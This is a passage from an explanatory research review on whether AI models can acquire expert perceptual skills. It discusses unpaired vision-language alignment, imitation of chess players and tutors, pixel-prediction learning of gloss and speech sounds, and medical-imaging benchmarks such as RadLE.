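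When the model was not asked to see the dish, its nearest neighbours for the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya" included a Sri Lankan lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea. When it was asked to see the dish, the model wrote about fried rice and omelette, and its nearest neighbours became other plates of food. Adding random visual words to the captions worsened the match with the vision model, so the details had to suit the scene.

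Wang and colleagues also had a smaller text-only model answer yes-or-no questions about images from captions alone. Asking it to imagine the scene raised its score from 64.78% to 67.14%, or about 55 more correct answers out of 2,334. The model evidently had some visual knowledge that it used only when prompted. But another model had captioned the images, so the text-only model was not recognising anything in them itself.

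### Matching the maps without a key

If the two maps were similar enough, it would be possible to work out which words go with which pictures without a single captioned example. The procedure has three steps:

1. Group unlabelled photographs into piles of similar ones, and measure the distance between every two piles on the vision model's map.
2. Measure the distance between every two words on the language model's map.
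3. Search for the assignment of words to piles that makes the two sets of distances agree best.

For each pair of piles, the search compares the distance between the piles with the distance between the words assigned to them. It minimises the sum of the squared differences over all pairs.

Suppose that the words are "cat", "dog" and "aeroplane", and the piles are A, B and C.

| Words | Distance | Piles | Distance |
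|---|---|---|---|
| cat–dog | 2 | A–C | 2 |
| dog–aeroplane | 8 | A–B | 8 |
| cat–aeroplane | 9 | B–C | 9 |

A and C are the only two piles close together, so they must be the cats and dogs, and B must be the aeroplanes. C is slightly further from B than A is, so C is the cats. This assignment has a total error of 0. Swapping cats and dogs gives an error of 1² + 1² = 2, while any assignment that puts "aeroplane" on the wrong pile gives at least 72. A little noise in the distances could therefore make the search confuse cats with dogs, but confusing either with aeroplanes would take a lot more.

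If cats and dogs were equally far from aeroplanes, swapping them would fit the distances equally well, so no search could determine which assignment was right. More concepts can break such ties. If wolves were added, for instance, dogs should lie closer to them than cats do. Two concepts have one distance between them, three have three, and ten have 45.

The last case matters for chick sexing. Even if a vision model separated the chicks perfectly into two piles, distance alone couldn't show which pile was male, because the distance from male to female is the same as the distance from female to male. Matching the piles to the descriptions would require other information. The instruction sheet compares the male bead to a ball, so pictures of balls might settle the question if the vision model placed them nearer to one pile. A single labelled chick would also settle it.

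### How well unpaired matching works

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried this on two collections of photographs, each with the same ten categories of animals and vehicles. They averaged the pictures in each category, which told the program which pictures belonged together but not what the pictures showed. With DINOv2, a vision model trained on images without captions or labels, the program named 80% of the categories correctly in one collection and 100% in the other, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

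A program then grouped the pictures by itself. With the best combination of models, 51.1% of the pictures ended up with the right label. This comes close to the test of success, because nobody had given the system a labelled example.

Accuracy fell as Schnaus and colleagues added categories, even though they had used the correct pairings to choose categories on which the two maps agreed. Some concepts, such as freedom of speech, may have no counterpart among pictures.

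Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, improved the method. They first matched 30 large groups of images to 30 large groups of captions, then repeatedly guessed individual pairs and rotated one map to fit them. For one pair of models, the new method classified 69.1% of pictures correctly, up from 37.3% with the 2025 method.

The match was still coarse. On average, 15.4% of the captions in the collection ranked ahead of the correct one, equivalent to 154 out of 1,000. Guessing would put 500 ahead, and CLIP, which learnt from 400 million captioned images, would put fewer than one. The system did somewhat worse, at 23.6%, when the pictures and captions came from different collections, but that test rules out that it was merely recovering hidden pairs.

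A result from the same month seems to contradict this one, but it comes from a stricter test. *Representation Alignment from a Few Paired Data via Distilled Optimal Transport* (2026) reports that three standard matching methods did little better than chance without any paired examples, and concludes that the two maps are not yet similar enough. The test counted only how often a method retrieved the right item, so a method that ranked the right caption 154th out of 1,000 would also fail. The starting point may also matter, since Schnaus and colleagues found that a random start gave their own search little useful information.

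These experiments are easier than learning an expert's cue because the captions describe what is visible in photographs, which most text does not, and any adult can tell the categories apart. Schnaus and colleagues also point out that nobody can yet reliably tell from unpaired data alone whether two maps are similar enough to match. A system that had matched its words to the wrong piles would have no way to detect the error.

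### What a few known pairs add

A small number of captioned pictures helps a great deal. With 20 captioned pictures, the system from 2026 matched or beat five of seven other methods that had 1,000. *SOTAlign* (Roschmann, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026) also combined a small number of pairs with a large amount of unpaired data, and aligned the two kinds of model better than earlier methods did.

In *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025), Han, Tong and colleagues trained language models on different mixtures of text and then connected them to a vision model. The models' ability to reason about images came mostly from training on code, mathematics and academic writing. Their ability to perceive what was in an image depended more on the vision model and the image training. Text that described how things looked was important, but the benefit of adding more of it soon levelled off.

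In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) tested the link more directly by transferring representations of words from text-only models into models that process images. For each word, they found the direction in a model's internal activity that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They then used 1,446 known words to work out how to rotate the text-only models' directions to fit those of a multimodal model.

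The rotation also worked for held-out words. In one test, the multimodal model was given two photographs of a dog side by side, with the rotated direction for "elephant" minus the one for "dog" added in one half. The model then reported an elephant in that half alone. Across many such pairs of objects, it named the new object in the altered half, and only there, 92% of the time.

That model had already learnt from images with text, so Murphy and Brostow repeated the experiment with 19 image classifiers that had never processed any text. They fitted the rotation on almost 600 class names and tested it on 120 others. Adding the direction for a class name multiplied the odds of that class relative to the others by about 20. On a logarithmic scale, this was only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own direction for the class. About two-thirds of the increase also went to closely related classes,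 so the names indicated roughly the right group of classes but didn't distinguish the right class very well.

The classifiers had also learnt from labelled photographs to tell all 120 of those classes apart. The rotation only roughly matched each class to its name, so it could not have helped with a distinction that the classifier had never learnt to make. If a vision model does not already separate round beads from flat ones, it has no group of pictures to match with the word "male".

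## Can a model learn a skill from records of experts' decisions?

If a model can learn a skill from experts' decisions, it may not matter that the experts never explained them. Many chick sexers cannot explain their decisions, but they make about a thousand an hour. Other professions keep records of their decisions, such as the diagnoses stored by clinics and every move stored by chess websites.

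Suppose a baker presses a finger into each batch of dough, watches the dent fill, and either bakes the dough or waits. An assistant records how long the dent took to fill and what the baker decided. If the baker waits when a dent takes two seconds to fill and bakes when it takes six, the cut-off is probably between the two, and a decision at four seconds halves the range. After a few hundred batches, a model could estimate the cut-off closely, even if the baker would deny having one.

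The log can show which of two rules the baker follows only if the rules sometimes lead to different decisions. If dents in the dough fill slowly on warm days and only then, "bake when the dent fills slowly" and "bake when the kitchen is warm" fit the baker's decisions equally well. Seeing what the baker does when a dent fills slowly on a cold day would help distinguish them.

A model can learn the rule behind experts' decisions only if the record also contains whatever the experts were responding to. More decisions can't make up for a missing cue, so the assistant's timings are essential.

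### Chess as a nearly complete record

Chess is well suited to learning from records of experts' decisions, because the records contain nearly everything the players had to go on. A strong player often sees a good move before working out why it is good, and nobody has written down all the patterns that make this possible. But an online game leaves a record of every position and every move, and the opponents usually can't see each other, so they have little other information to use.

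In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Maia-3 to predict people's moves in fast games on the chess website Lichess. The model receives the current position, the seven positions before it and both players' ratings, which measure their strength. It predicted the exact move in 57.1% of about 884,000 test positions. The test left out the first ten moves of each game, which a model could easily memorise. A score near 100% is probably impossible, because two players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position.

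Moves also reveal habits that players may not know they have. Monroe and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which McIlroy-Young and colleagues reliably identified individual players from a few of their games.

Predicting a weak player's move often means predicting a mistake, so a good predictor is not necessarily a good player. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, trained a model on 1.07 billion Lichess games between players rated at least 1800. The model played whichever legal move it gave the highest probability, without searching ahead. It reached a rating of 1837 against the chess engine Stockfish, measured on the engine's own scale, which is not comparable with players' ratings.

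Badanin describes this model as far weaker than a network of similar size that learned from Stockfish's evaluations of moves. Those evaluations contain much more information than a game, which shows only the move someone played in each position. Even so, the comparison suggests that the human games, rather than the size of the network, limit an imitator's strength.

### Better than the players

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, found that a model trained to predict human chess moves can sometimes play better than the humans did. They trained models on the text of Lichess games, one character at a time, each using only games by players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models received no picture of the board and no rules. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

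The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed 1500.

The improvement depended on how the models chose among the moves they predicted. A setting called the temperature, τ, changes the probability pᵢ of each option to

pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ).

At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same. If a model gives one move a probability of 40% and two others 30% each, lowering τ to 0.1 raises the first move's probability to about 90%. At 0.001, the lowest setting in the experiment, the model practically always plays that move.

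At a sampling temperature of τ = 1, a perfect predictor plays as if it picked a player at random for each move and copied that player. Its moves are on average as good as the players' moves, so it can't outdo the best of them. Always choosing the most likely move amounts to taking a vote among the players, which can be right more often than any one of them.

Take three players, A, B and C, and four positions:

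| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Player B | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Player C | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Model's probability for the right move | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Model's most likely move | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |

In the first three positions, each player makes one mistake, and no two players make it in the same position, so each player gets two out of three right. A model that chooses moves at τ = 1 also averages two out of three, while a model that always plays its most likely move gets all three right.

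In position 4, A and B fall for the same trap. The model gives the losing move a probability of 2/3 and so plays it every time, although copying a player chosen at random would avoid the trap a third of the time. Over all four positions the model gets three right, the same as C, so it no longer beats the best player. More games by the same players would only make the 2/3 estimate more certain.

The vote can also work with a single person's record if that person's mistakes are random. The baker in the earlier calculation judged 95% of batches correctly. If the log contained the true state of the dough, a model that always predicted the baker's most likely decision would be right about every batch, because it would not repeat the baker's random mistakes.

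Zhang and colleagues analysed 100 games played by the model with the lowest ceiling to find where the benefit came from. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the model's estimated chance of winning from 37.8% to about 40% on average. It also raised how often the model chose the move Stockfish rated best, from 22.6% to 29.6%. Most of the gain came from large improvements in a few positions. This makes sense if weak players usually play reasonably well but make different blunders.

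### Mistakes that survive the vote

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not improve on them because its training games were not varied enough. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 may not play like a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. They found that players' moves did vary less in the data with the higher rating ceilings.

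This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm. Variety could be measured only in positions that occurred more than 100 times, which excludes most of the middle of the game. Better players may also agree more often because they are right more often, and a measure of variety can't distinguish agreement on good moves from agreement on mistakes.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated the experts so that they could control the mistakes. Each simulated expert knew a random 20% of the facts about a fictional world and had random false beliefs about the rest. A small language model was trained on what 100 of these experts wrote. When it always gave its most likely answer, it got more than 80% of the facts right. On a typical question, about 20 experts agreed on the right answer, and the other 80 were spread across many wrong ones.

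Real people often share misconceptions, as Abreu and colleagues point out. A model may still outdo its sources if people mostly write about what they know. For two experts, a and b, they prove that this requires the average of

[r(a) − r(b)] × [g(a) − g(b)]

over all cases to be above zero. Here r is how well each expert does on a case, and g is the probability that the record of such a case comes from that expert. In other words, whoever is better at a type of case should also supply more of the record for it. A hospital that sends difficult scans to its best radiologist would tend to meet this condition, but one that shares out scans at random would not.

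Voting can't produce a good move that none of the players would make. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. If every player falls for the same trap, a model could learn to avoid it only if the record showed that the trap loses. The game texts in their experiment gave the result after the moves, so the model could not use it when choosing what to play.

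### Turning decisions into advice

A chess model can play without being able to explain its moves any better than the players could. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can also turn experts' decisions into advice people can follow.

The study used 700 online maths lessons with children in the first to fifth grades. Each record contained four messages ending in a child's mistake, followed by a novice tutor's reply and an expert's alternative. In one, a child was asked how many cookies Mike has left after eating three of his four, and answered ten. The novice called it a good try and awarded a point, while the expert suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the ones Mike ate.

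Tutoring by text suits this method because the tutor and the model see the same words, with no tone of voice or facial expression missing from the record. Even so, Cho and colleagues could use only 122 of the 280 conversations set aside for testing, because the others didn't contain enough information to work out the original maths problem.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, read 320 other conversations and listed eight steps that expert tutors seemed to follow, such as acknowledging the child's effort and asking questions that lead the child to the correct answer. For comparison, Cho and colleagues used a guide that other researchers had developed by interviewing four expert tutors, a method called cognitive task analysis. In that guide, tutors infer the type of error, choose a strategy and identify the intention behind it.

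GPT-4o then replied to the 122 test conversations with one set of steps or the other. It also scored the replies from 0 to 10 for how useful, caring and human they sounded, and the overall score was the average of the three. Replies based on the steps it had derived from the conversations scored higher than all the alternatives:

| Compared with | Difference in overall score |
|---|---|
| Replies with no guidance | 0.72 |
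| The expert tutors' own replies | 0.68 |
| Steps GPT-4o wrote without reading any conversations | 0.28 |
| The guide based on interviews | 0.25 |

The second experiment tested whether the steps could help people. Cho and colleagues recruited adults who had never tutored maths. Each person studied one set of guidance, or none, and replied to five mistakes. Between 85 and 99 people in each group completed the task properly. GPT-4o scored the replies only for usefulness and caring.

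Without guidance, novices scored 0.84 points below the experts. With the guide based on interviews, they scored 0.43 points below, and with the steps derived from conversations, they scored 0.09 points above. The difference between the two kinds of guidance, about 0.52 points, was statistically significant.

These results are weaker than the paper's title suggests. In both experiments, the steps from conversations scored significantly higher than the interview guide on caring but not on usefulness. General tips from a college website, unrelated to maths, did as well overall. However, the steps from conversations scored 0.40 points higher than those tips on usefulness, which is better evidence that GPT-4o had learnt something about teaching maths.

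The interviewed experts seem mainly to have left out how much they encourage children. Their guide listed encouragement only as one of many options, while in GPT-4o's steps, tutors begin and end with it. This shows how records of decisions can help with the second part of perceptual calibration, giving each feature the right weight, because a record of replies shows how often each item on an interview's list made a difference. It isn't a good example of knowledge that people are unable to state, since an expert could easily have said how much encouragement matters.

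It's also unclear how much of the advice came from the experts' replies. When Cho and colleagues repeated the first experiment with two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the steps derived from conversations again beat the interview guide. But they did not do significantly better than steps the same models wrote without the conversations. Those models may already have learned enough about teaching during training.

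The scores are imperfect evidence of how good the replies were. Eight people with tutoring experience rated 40 of the replies, and their ranking correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness. Other models gave scores broadly similar to GPT-4o's. None of the new replies were sent to a child, so the experiments can't show whether any child would have learnt more from them.

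### Customer support, where the outcomes are known

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied a tool whose training data did include outcomes. It suggested replies to agents who gave technical support by text chat for a business software company. The developer trained GPT-3 further on past chats, labelled with results such as whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took, and gave extra weight to chats by the best agents.

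This goes beyond predicting what a typical agent would type. In the chess example, the equivalent is learning that C wins more often and giving C's moves more weight, so that C's move could outweigh A's and B's in position 4. This would not help with a mistake that C made too.

The best agents also had habits that a transcript can record. For instance, they tended to ask more questions before offering a solution, which kept them from solving the wrong problem.

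The company introduced the tool gradually, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare agents who had it with those who did not yet. Across 5,172 agents, the tool increased the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15% on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. New agents with the tool did as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six. The best and most experienced agents solved a slightly smaller share of problems than before, and their customers were slightly less satisfied.

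We would expect this if the tool had learnt the best agents' methods and passed them on to the others. Beginners would gain a lot, but experts would gain nothing because they already use those methods. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that weaker agents' messages became more like those of stronger agents, with similarity rising from 0.55 to 0.61 on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. They call this evidence only suggestive, because the topics of the chats may also have changed.

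Other explanations fit the main result about as well. The tool also gave agents links to the company's technical documents, which are ordinary written knowledge. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines, and the tool made their English sound more like a native speaker's. Any competent assistant would help beginners more than experts, wherever its competence came from. The study could not separate these explanations because it did not compare the tool with a version that had the same documents and fluent English but no training on the best agents' chats.

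When the tool was down, agents still finished chats faster than they had before getting it, especially after several months of use. This improvement appeared only among those who had followed its suggestions closely from the start. So people can learn from such a tool, although this doesn't show that they learnt what the best agents knew.

A later field experiment suggests that it may be easier to improve how agents reply than how well they solve problems. *Generative AI at Work* found little average change in customer satisfaction, but *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that a similar tool at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, shortened chats and raised customers' ratings. Customers were no less likely to come back for help within three days, however, which suggests that agents weren't solving more of their problems. The tool also disrupted the work of the best agents.

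In the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, agents chose what to send customers and used only 38% of the tool's suggestions, so the results don't show how well the tool would have done on its own. Over time, even the best agents, including those who gained nothing from the suggestions, followed more of them. The developer kept using the best agents' chats for training. If those agents increasingly send what the tool suggests, later versions will have fewer of the agents' own decisions to learn from, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw no sign of the tool getting worse during the study.

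## Does training on images, sound and video supply what text lacks?

A film of the baker at work would show the dent in the dough filling back up, which is missing from his log of decisions. A model trained on such films would receive this cue without anyone having to describe, time or even notice it. Whether the model would learn to use the cue depends on what its training rewards.

### Predicting the rest of a recording

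A computer stores a greyscale photograph as a grid of pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. If a program reads the grid from left to right and top to bottom, like a page, the photograph becomes a sequence, and a model can learn to predict each pixel from the ones before it. The penalty works as it does for words. For a picture with pixels x₁ to xₙ, it is

−log₂ p(x₁) − log₂ p(x₂|x₁) − … − log₂ p(xₙ|x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

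A sound recording is also a sequence, often of 16,000 numbers a second for speech, and a film is a sequence of photographs.

The best predictor of a pixel is usually the pixel next to it, because neighboring pixels tend to show the same thing, such as sky. But some facts about a scene affect the whole picture. If the light comes from the left, every bump casts its shadow to the right, so a model that uses the top of the picture to work out the light's direction will predict the bottom better.

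Training a model to predict video rewards it for learning how things behave. Suppose the baker presses dents 10 mm deep into two pieces of dough. One recovers 20% of the remaining depth each second and the other recovers 40%. After one second the dents are 8 mm and 6 mm deep, and after five seconds they are 3.3 mm and 0.8 mm deep. A model that has seen the first second can predict the next four only if it picks up how fast each dent is filling, which is roughly what the baker is judging. Training on such video would therefore encourage the model to represent springiness even if no language had a word for it, but training on a single photograph of the dent would not.

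Many models that learn from recordings predict something other than the next pixel. Some fill in hidden patches of a picture, and others pick out the real continuation of a recording from several wrong ones. Chatbots that accept pictures mostly learn to predict the words that go with a picture, not the picture itself. So models "trained on images" may have been trained on different tasks, which can lead them to learn different features.

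### Learning to see gloss

People can tell at a glance whether a surface is shiny, although no simple pattern of pixels indicates it. Highlights change shape with the bumps in the surface and with the lighting. In *Unsupervised learning predicts human perception and misperception of gloss*, Storrs, Anderson and Fleming (2021) asked whether a network could learn to see gloss just by modelling pictures.

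Storrs and colleagues used computer graphics to make 10,000 pictures of bumpy surfaces, some glossy and some matte, with different colours, depths of relief and lighting. They then trained a PixelVAE, a type of network that predicts a picture pixel by pixel, without giving it any labels for gloss. It bases each prediction on the earlier pixels and on ten numbers that it has learnt to use as a summary of the whole picture. For comparison, they trained a second network on the same pictures with the labels "high gloss" and "low gloss".

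The glossy and matte surfaces ended up in different regions of the first network's ten-number summaries. From these summaries, a simple classifier could tell them apart in new pictures with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 99.4% for the network trained on labels. The classifier needed labels to find the boundary, so pixel prediction separated the two kinds of surface but didn't establish which was called glossy.

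Twenty people then rated the glossiness of 50 new surfaces. The pixel-predicting network accounted for 84% of the variation in their average ratings, and the label-trained network for 40%. The surfaces' true reflectance accounted for 73%, so the pixel-predicting network was a better predictor of how glossy the surfaces looked to people than their actual reflectance was.

The network could do so because it made many of the same mistakes as people, who usually think that a bumpier surface is glossier, even when the material is the same. Storrs and colleagues made 20 sequences of pictures in which only the depth of the bumps changed. In 13 of them, the surface looked glossier to people as the bumps deepened, and in the other seven it looked glossiest at a middle depth. The network predicted the correct pattern for 18 of the 20 sequences. Its median R² was 0.71, while the label-trained network's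 was −1.45, which is far worse than predicting the average value every time.

Storrs and colleagues had chosen sequences on which the two networks disagreed. This is a sensible way to find out which one is more like a person, but it means −1.45 doesn't describe the label-trained network's performance on ordinary pictures. Predicting or compressing images isn't enough by itself. A simpler network that learnt to compress and reconstruct the pictures matched people's judgements less well than the true reflectance did. The PixelVAE also failed on materials unlike those it had trained on, such as fabrics with high-contrast patterns.

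A later study from an overlapping team makes the match with people less impressive. In *Human gloss perception reproduced by tiny neural networks*, Morimoto, Akbarinia and colleagues (2026) collected gloss ratings for thousands of rendered objects. Very small networks trained on these ratings could reproduce them, whereas estimating the true reflectance took deep networks. People may therefore judge gloss from a few fairly simple features of the picture. Storrs and colleagues had found that the PixelVAE was sensitive to the size, sharpness and contrast of the highlights. If people rely on similar features, a model can agree with them without working out the physics of the surface.

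This is still good evidence that a network can acquire an ordinary perceptual skill from recordings that nobody has labelled or described. But a hospital doesn't want a network that reproduces a radiologist's illusions. Expert skill is usually judged by accuracy, and the label-trained network was just as accurate.

### Learning the sounds of a language

Adults who grew up speaking Japanese often struggle to hear the difference between the English "r" and "l", a distinction Japanese doesn't use to tell words apart. Japanese babies seem to learn to ignore the difference from listening, without anyone teaching them to.

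Computer models that learn from unlabelled speech can develop the same difficulty. In 2021 the cognitive scientist Thomas Schatz and his colleagues trained models on recordings of either Japanese or American English. The models trained on Japanese were worse than the others at distinguishing the English "r" from "l". These models learnt which kinds of short slices of speech were common, without using the order of the slices, so they were not predicting the next sound. Another method, contrastive predictive coding, trains a model to pick out the real next stretch of a recording from among wrong ones. Models trained this way on one language also tend to distinguish its sounds better than those of another.

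A learner that predicts speech has little reason to tell "r" from "l" in Japanese recordings, but it does in English ones, where confusing them makes it harder to predict whether a sentence is about a "lock" or a "rock". Such a learner becomes sensitive to differences that help it model what it hears, and can become less sensitive to others. It could therefore miss a cue that an expert uses if the cue does little to help it predict the recording.

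### A shadow that barely affects the loss

Gloss was hard to miss in the pictures that Storrs and colleagues used, because it was one of only a few things that varied and it changed pixels all over the surface. A small tumour changes only a few of the pixels in an X-ray, and X-rays differ from each other in many other ways.

If a good model has a loss of 3 bits per pixel on a 512 × 512-pixel scan, mostly from unpredictable noise, its total loss is 786,432 bits. Recognising a faint 400-pixel shadow as a tumour might reduce the loss by 0.05 bits on each of its pixels, or 20 bits in total, which is 0.0025% of the loss. If only one scan in a hundred has such a shadow, the average reduction is 0.2 bits per scan, about one part in four million.

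A perfect predictor would still use the shadow, because any saving lowers the loss. A real model has limited capacity and training, and it can lower its loss far more by predicting the ribs accurately. It may be able to save most of those 20 bits without recognising the tumour, because after a few slightly dark pixels it can predict that the next ones will be slightly dark too, whether they belong to a tumour or a blood vessel.

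Putting the outcome in the same file helps less than one might expect. If one patient in a hundred has the tumour, then a model that knows only this rate loses an average of

−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.08 bits

on the diagnosis. This is the most it can save by learning to diagnose tumours, and it is less than the 0.2 bits it could save on the pixels. So an outcome can be present in the training data and still have almost no influence on what a model learns.

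If the model instead trains only to predict the diagnosis, those 0.08 bits are the whole loss. The file contains the same information, but the model can no longer reduce its loss by predicting the ribs more accurately.

These figures are invented, and they don't show that pixel prediction always discards faint cues. A network may represent a small feature because it happens to be useful for something else. But the prediction objective doesn't specifically favour the features that a doctor cares about.

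### Training on the answer

The best-known example of what outcomes can add comes from photographs of the retina. In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues trained networks on these photographs together with facts about the patients, and found that a network could tell whether a photograph came from a man or a woman. Clinicians had not known this was possible. They had been looking at retinas for generations but had no reason to guess a patient's sex from one.

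No expert could have taught the network this cue. The network learned it by training on photographs paired with the outcomes in patients' files. We therefore can't judge what a recording contains by asking experts what they see in it.

However, a network trained on an answer may ignore whatever the answer doesn't depend on. In the gloss study, the network trained on labels separated glossy from matte surfaces almost perfectly but kept less information about the lighting and the depth of the bumps than the pixel-predicting network did. The pixel-predicting network would therefore be the better starting point for working out where the light was coming from.

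Biopsy results and other confirmed outcomes are expensive to obtain, so many medical models learn from radiologists' reports instead. DAMO RADAR, an Alibaba model that reads CT scans of the abdomen, learned from more than 400,000 examinations and the reports radiologists had already written about them, according to Qazinform's *Alibaba's AI detects cancer from CT scans*. 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026) adds that the model first learns to find each organ, then connects that part of the scan with the report's description of it. This should help with faint cues, because a small lesion in the pancreas takes up a much larger share of the pancreas than of the abdomen.

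In nearly 40,000 examinations, RADAR's average AUC across 146 findings was 0.913. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5. In a separate test on 300 patients, RADAR's average performance was better than that of 23 of 26 radiologists, and the three who did slightly better were all senior. When radiologists used the model as an assistant, they detected about 10% more of the disease and spent 30.7% less time on each scan.

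The model learnt from radiologists' reports, but it may have outperformed most radiologists by averaging out their random slips, like the chess models that played better than the players they had learnt from. If so, it would still inherit any mistake that most radiologists make. The test also put the doctors at a disadvantage, because in a hospital they would normally know the patient's symptoms, history and laboratory results.

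### Radiology's Last Exam

Radiology seems ideal for a multimodal model, since the scan appears to contain everything needed for the diagnosis. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) comes close to testing this idea with 50 difficult X-rays, CT images and MRI images. It includes only cases with a single clear diagnosis that a reader could make from the image alone.

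Four qualified radiologists, four trainees and five general-purpose models each gave one diagnosis per case. An exact diagnosis received one point, and a partly correct diagnosis received half a point. The qualified radiologists averaged 83% and the trainees 45%. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 30%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 29%, and the worst model scored 1%.

The radiologists scored 83%, so most of the images did contain enough information. The trainees scored much lower on the same images. Having the cue in the image was therefore not enough for them or for the models. The radiologists' additional ability is a large part of what this report calls perceptual calibration.

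GPT-5's mistakes included failures to see an abnormality and failures to interpret one it had seen. In one case, the lower end of the tube from the left kidney had ballooned into the bladder. The model missed this and reported cysts in both kidneys, although the kidneys were normal. In another case, it noticed the raised collarbone, which was the important clue, but diagnosed a dislocated shoulder when the dislocated joint was the one between the collarbone and the shoulder blade. Longer reasoning made almost no difference: GPT-5 scored 25% at its lowest reasoning setting and 26% at its highest, although the average time per case rose from about 10 seconds to 66.

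Newer models soon did better. In November 2025, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Google's next model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, scored 51% through its web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through the programming interface. GPT-5 had failed to diagnose one patient's appendicitis because it couldn't reliably find the appendix. Gemini 3.0 Pro found it, described the swelling around it and got the diagnosis right.

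The claim that Gemini surpassed the trainees is less secure than the title suggests. In the original paper, the trainees' scores were 57% on CT images, 58% on MRI images and 53% on X-rays. These can't average 45%. Weighted by the number of cases, they average

(24 × 57 + 13 × 58 + 13 × 53) / 50 ≈ 56%.

If that figure is right, Gemini did slightly worse than the trainees in one test and matched them in the other. With only four trainees and 50 cases, the comparison is rough either way.

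A second version of the exam, RadLE 2.0, has 200 cases, and its results include models from 2026. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that the most accurate model nearly matched the human experts when only correct answers counted. On the main score, which also took account of confidence, the experts got 988.7 points out of 2,000 and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, got 758.

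On this scoring, a confident correct answer earns full marks, which works out at 10 points per case, a confident wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. A model that got 120 cases right and 80 wrong, with full confidence in every answer, would score 400. If it gave the same 120 correct answers but said "I don't know" to the other 80, it would score 1,200 without being any better at recognising disease. The remaining gap in the main score may therefore have as much to do with judging when to trust an answer, which is closer to probability calibration, as with seeing what is in the scan.

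Results on other medical images suggest that general-purpose models are still limited in visual skill. In *MedBench v5* (2026), the leading models scored very similarly on clinical questions asked in text, but even the best averaged only about 50 points on tasks with images. Those tasks included recognising what was in a single scan and comparing scans from different dates.

*CaseScope* (2026) tests fine visual discrimination by having models diagnose disease from pathology images, in which different conditions can look much alike. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the exact diagnosis in 60.6% of cases in the paper's teaching collection and 37.8% in its atlas collection, compared with 39.9% and 25.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude's three best guesses included the right answer in 55.1% of the atlas cases. It could often narrow the diagnosis to a few possibilities without picking the right one, and a trained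 eye should help most with that final choice.

### Tasting a photograph

A scan records the part of the body that the radiologist needs to see, whereas a photograph of food doesn't record how the food tastes. People still form expectations about the taste from the photograph. In *FoodSense*, Ishraq, Aarushi and colleagues (2026) asked people to look at photographs of food and rate how good or bad they expected its taste, smell, texture and sound to be. They collected 66,842 sets of ratings of 2,987 photographs.

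Ishraq and colleagues then trained Gemma 3 27B, a multimodal model from Google, on the ratings of some of the pictures and tested it on others. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.37 with people's average ratings. The correlation was 0.40 each for taste, smell and texture, and 0.29 for sound. Before this training, the model's average correlation was 0.21. The best of the other models, none of which had trained on the ratings, reached 0.25.

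A correlation of 0.37 sounds poor, and noise in the averages doesn't explain it. They were reliable enough that a perfect predictor could have reached about 0.84 for sound and 0.90 or more for the other senses. But individual people disagreed a great deal about the same picture. If r₁ is the reliability of one person's rating and rₖ the reliability of the group's average, then one person's rating should correlate with the average of the others at roughly

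√(r₁ × rₖ).

For taste, Ishraq and colleagues report reliabilities of 0.169 and 0.813, which gives √(0.169 × 0.813) ≈ 0.37. The same calculation gives about 0.40 for smell, 0.37 for texture and 0.27 for sound. The trained model slightly exceeded all four values. It predicted the group's expectations about as well as a randomly chosen person's answer would. So these results don't show that the model was worse than people at imagining food from a photograph.

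The untrained models may have been rating something different from what people rated. People rated their expectations from "very bad" to "very good", but the instructions to the models asked only for an estimate of the "likely sensory experience" out of five. Under those instructions, a low score for sound could reasonably mean that the food was quiet. Even the trained model seems to have scored a plate of steak and rice this way, giving its sound 2.5 because the dish would be fairly quiet, while people gave it 4.1.

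The study also shows that a model can have a small average error without telling the pictures apart. InternVL2.5, one of the untrained models, had an average error of 0.31 for sound, about half that of the trained model, because it rated nearly every dish close to the average. Its ratings had a correlation of only 0.19 with people's ratings.

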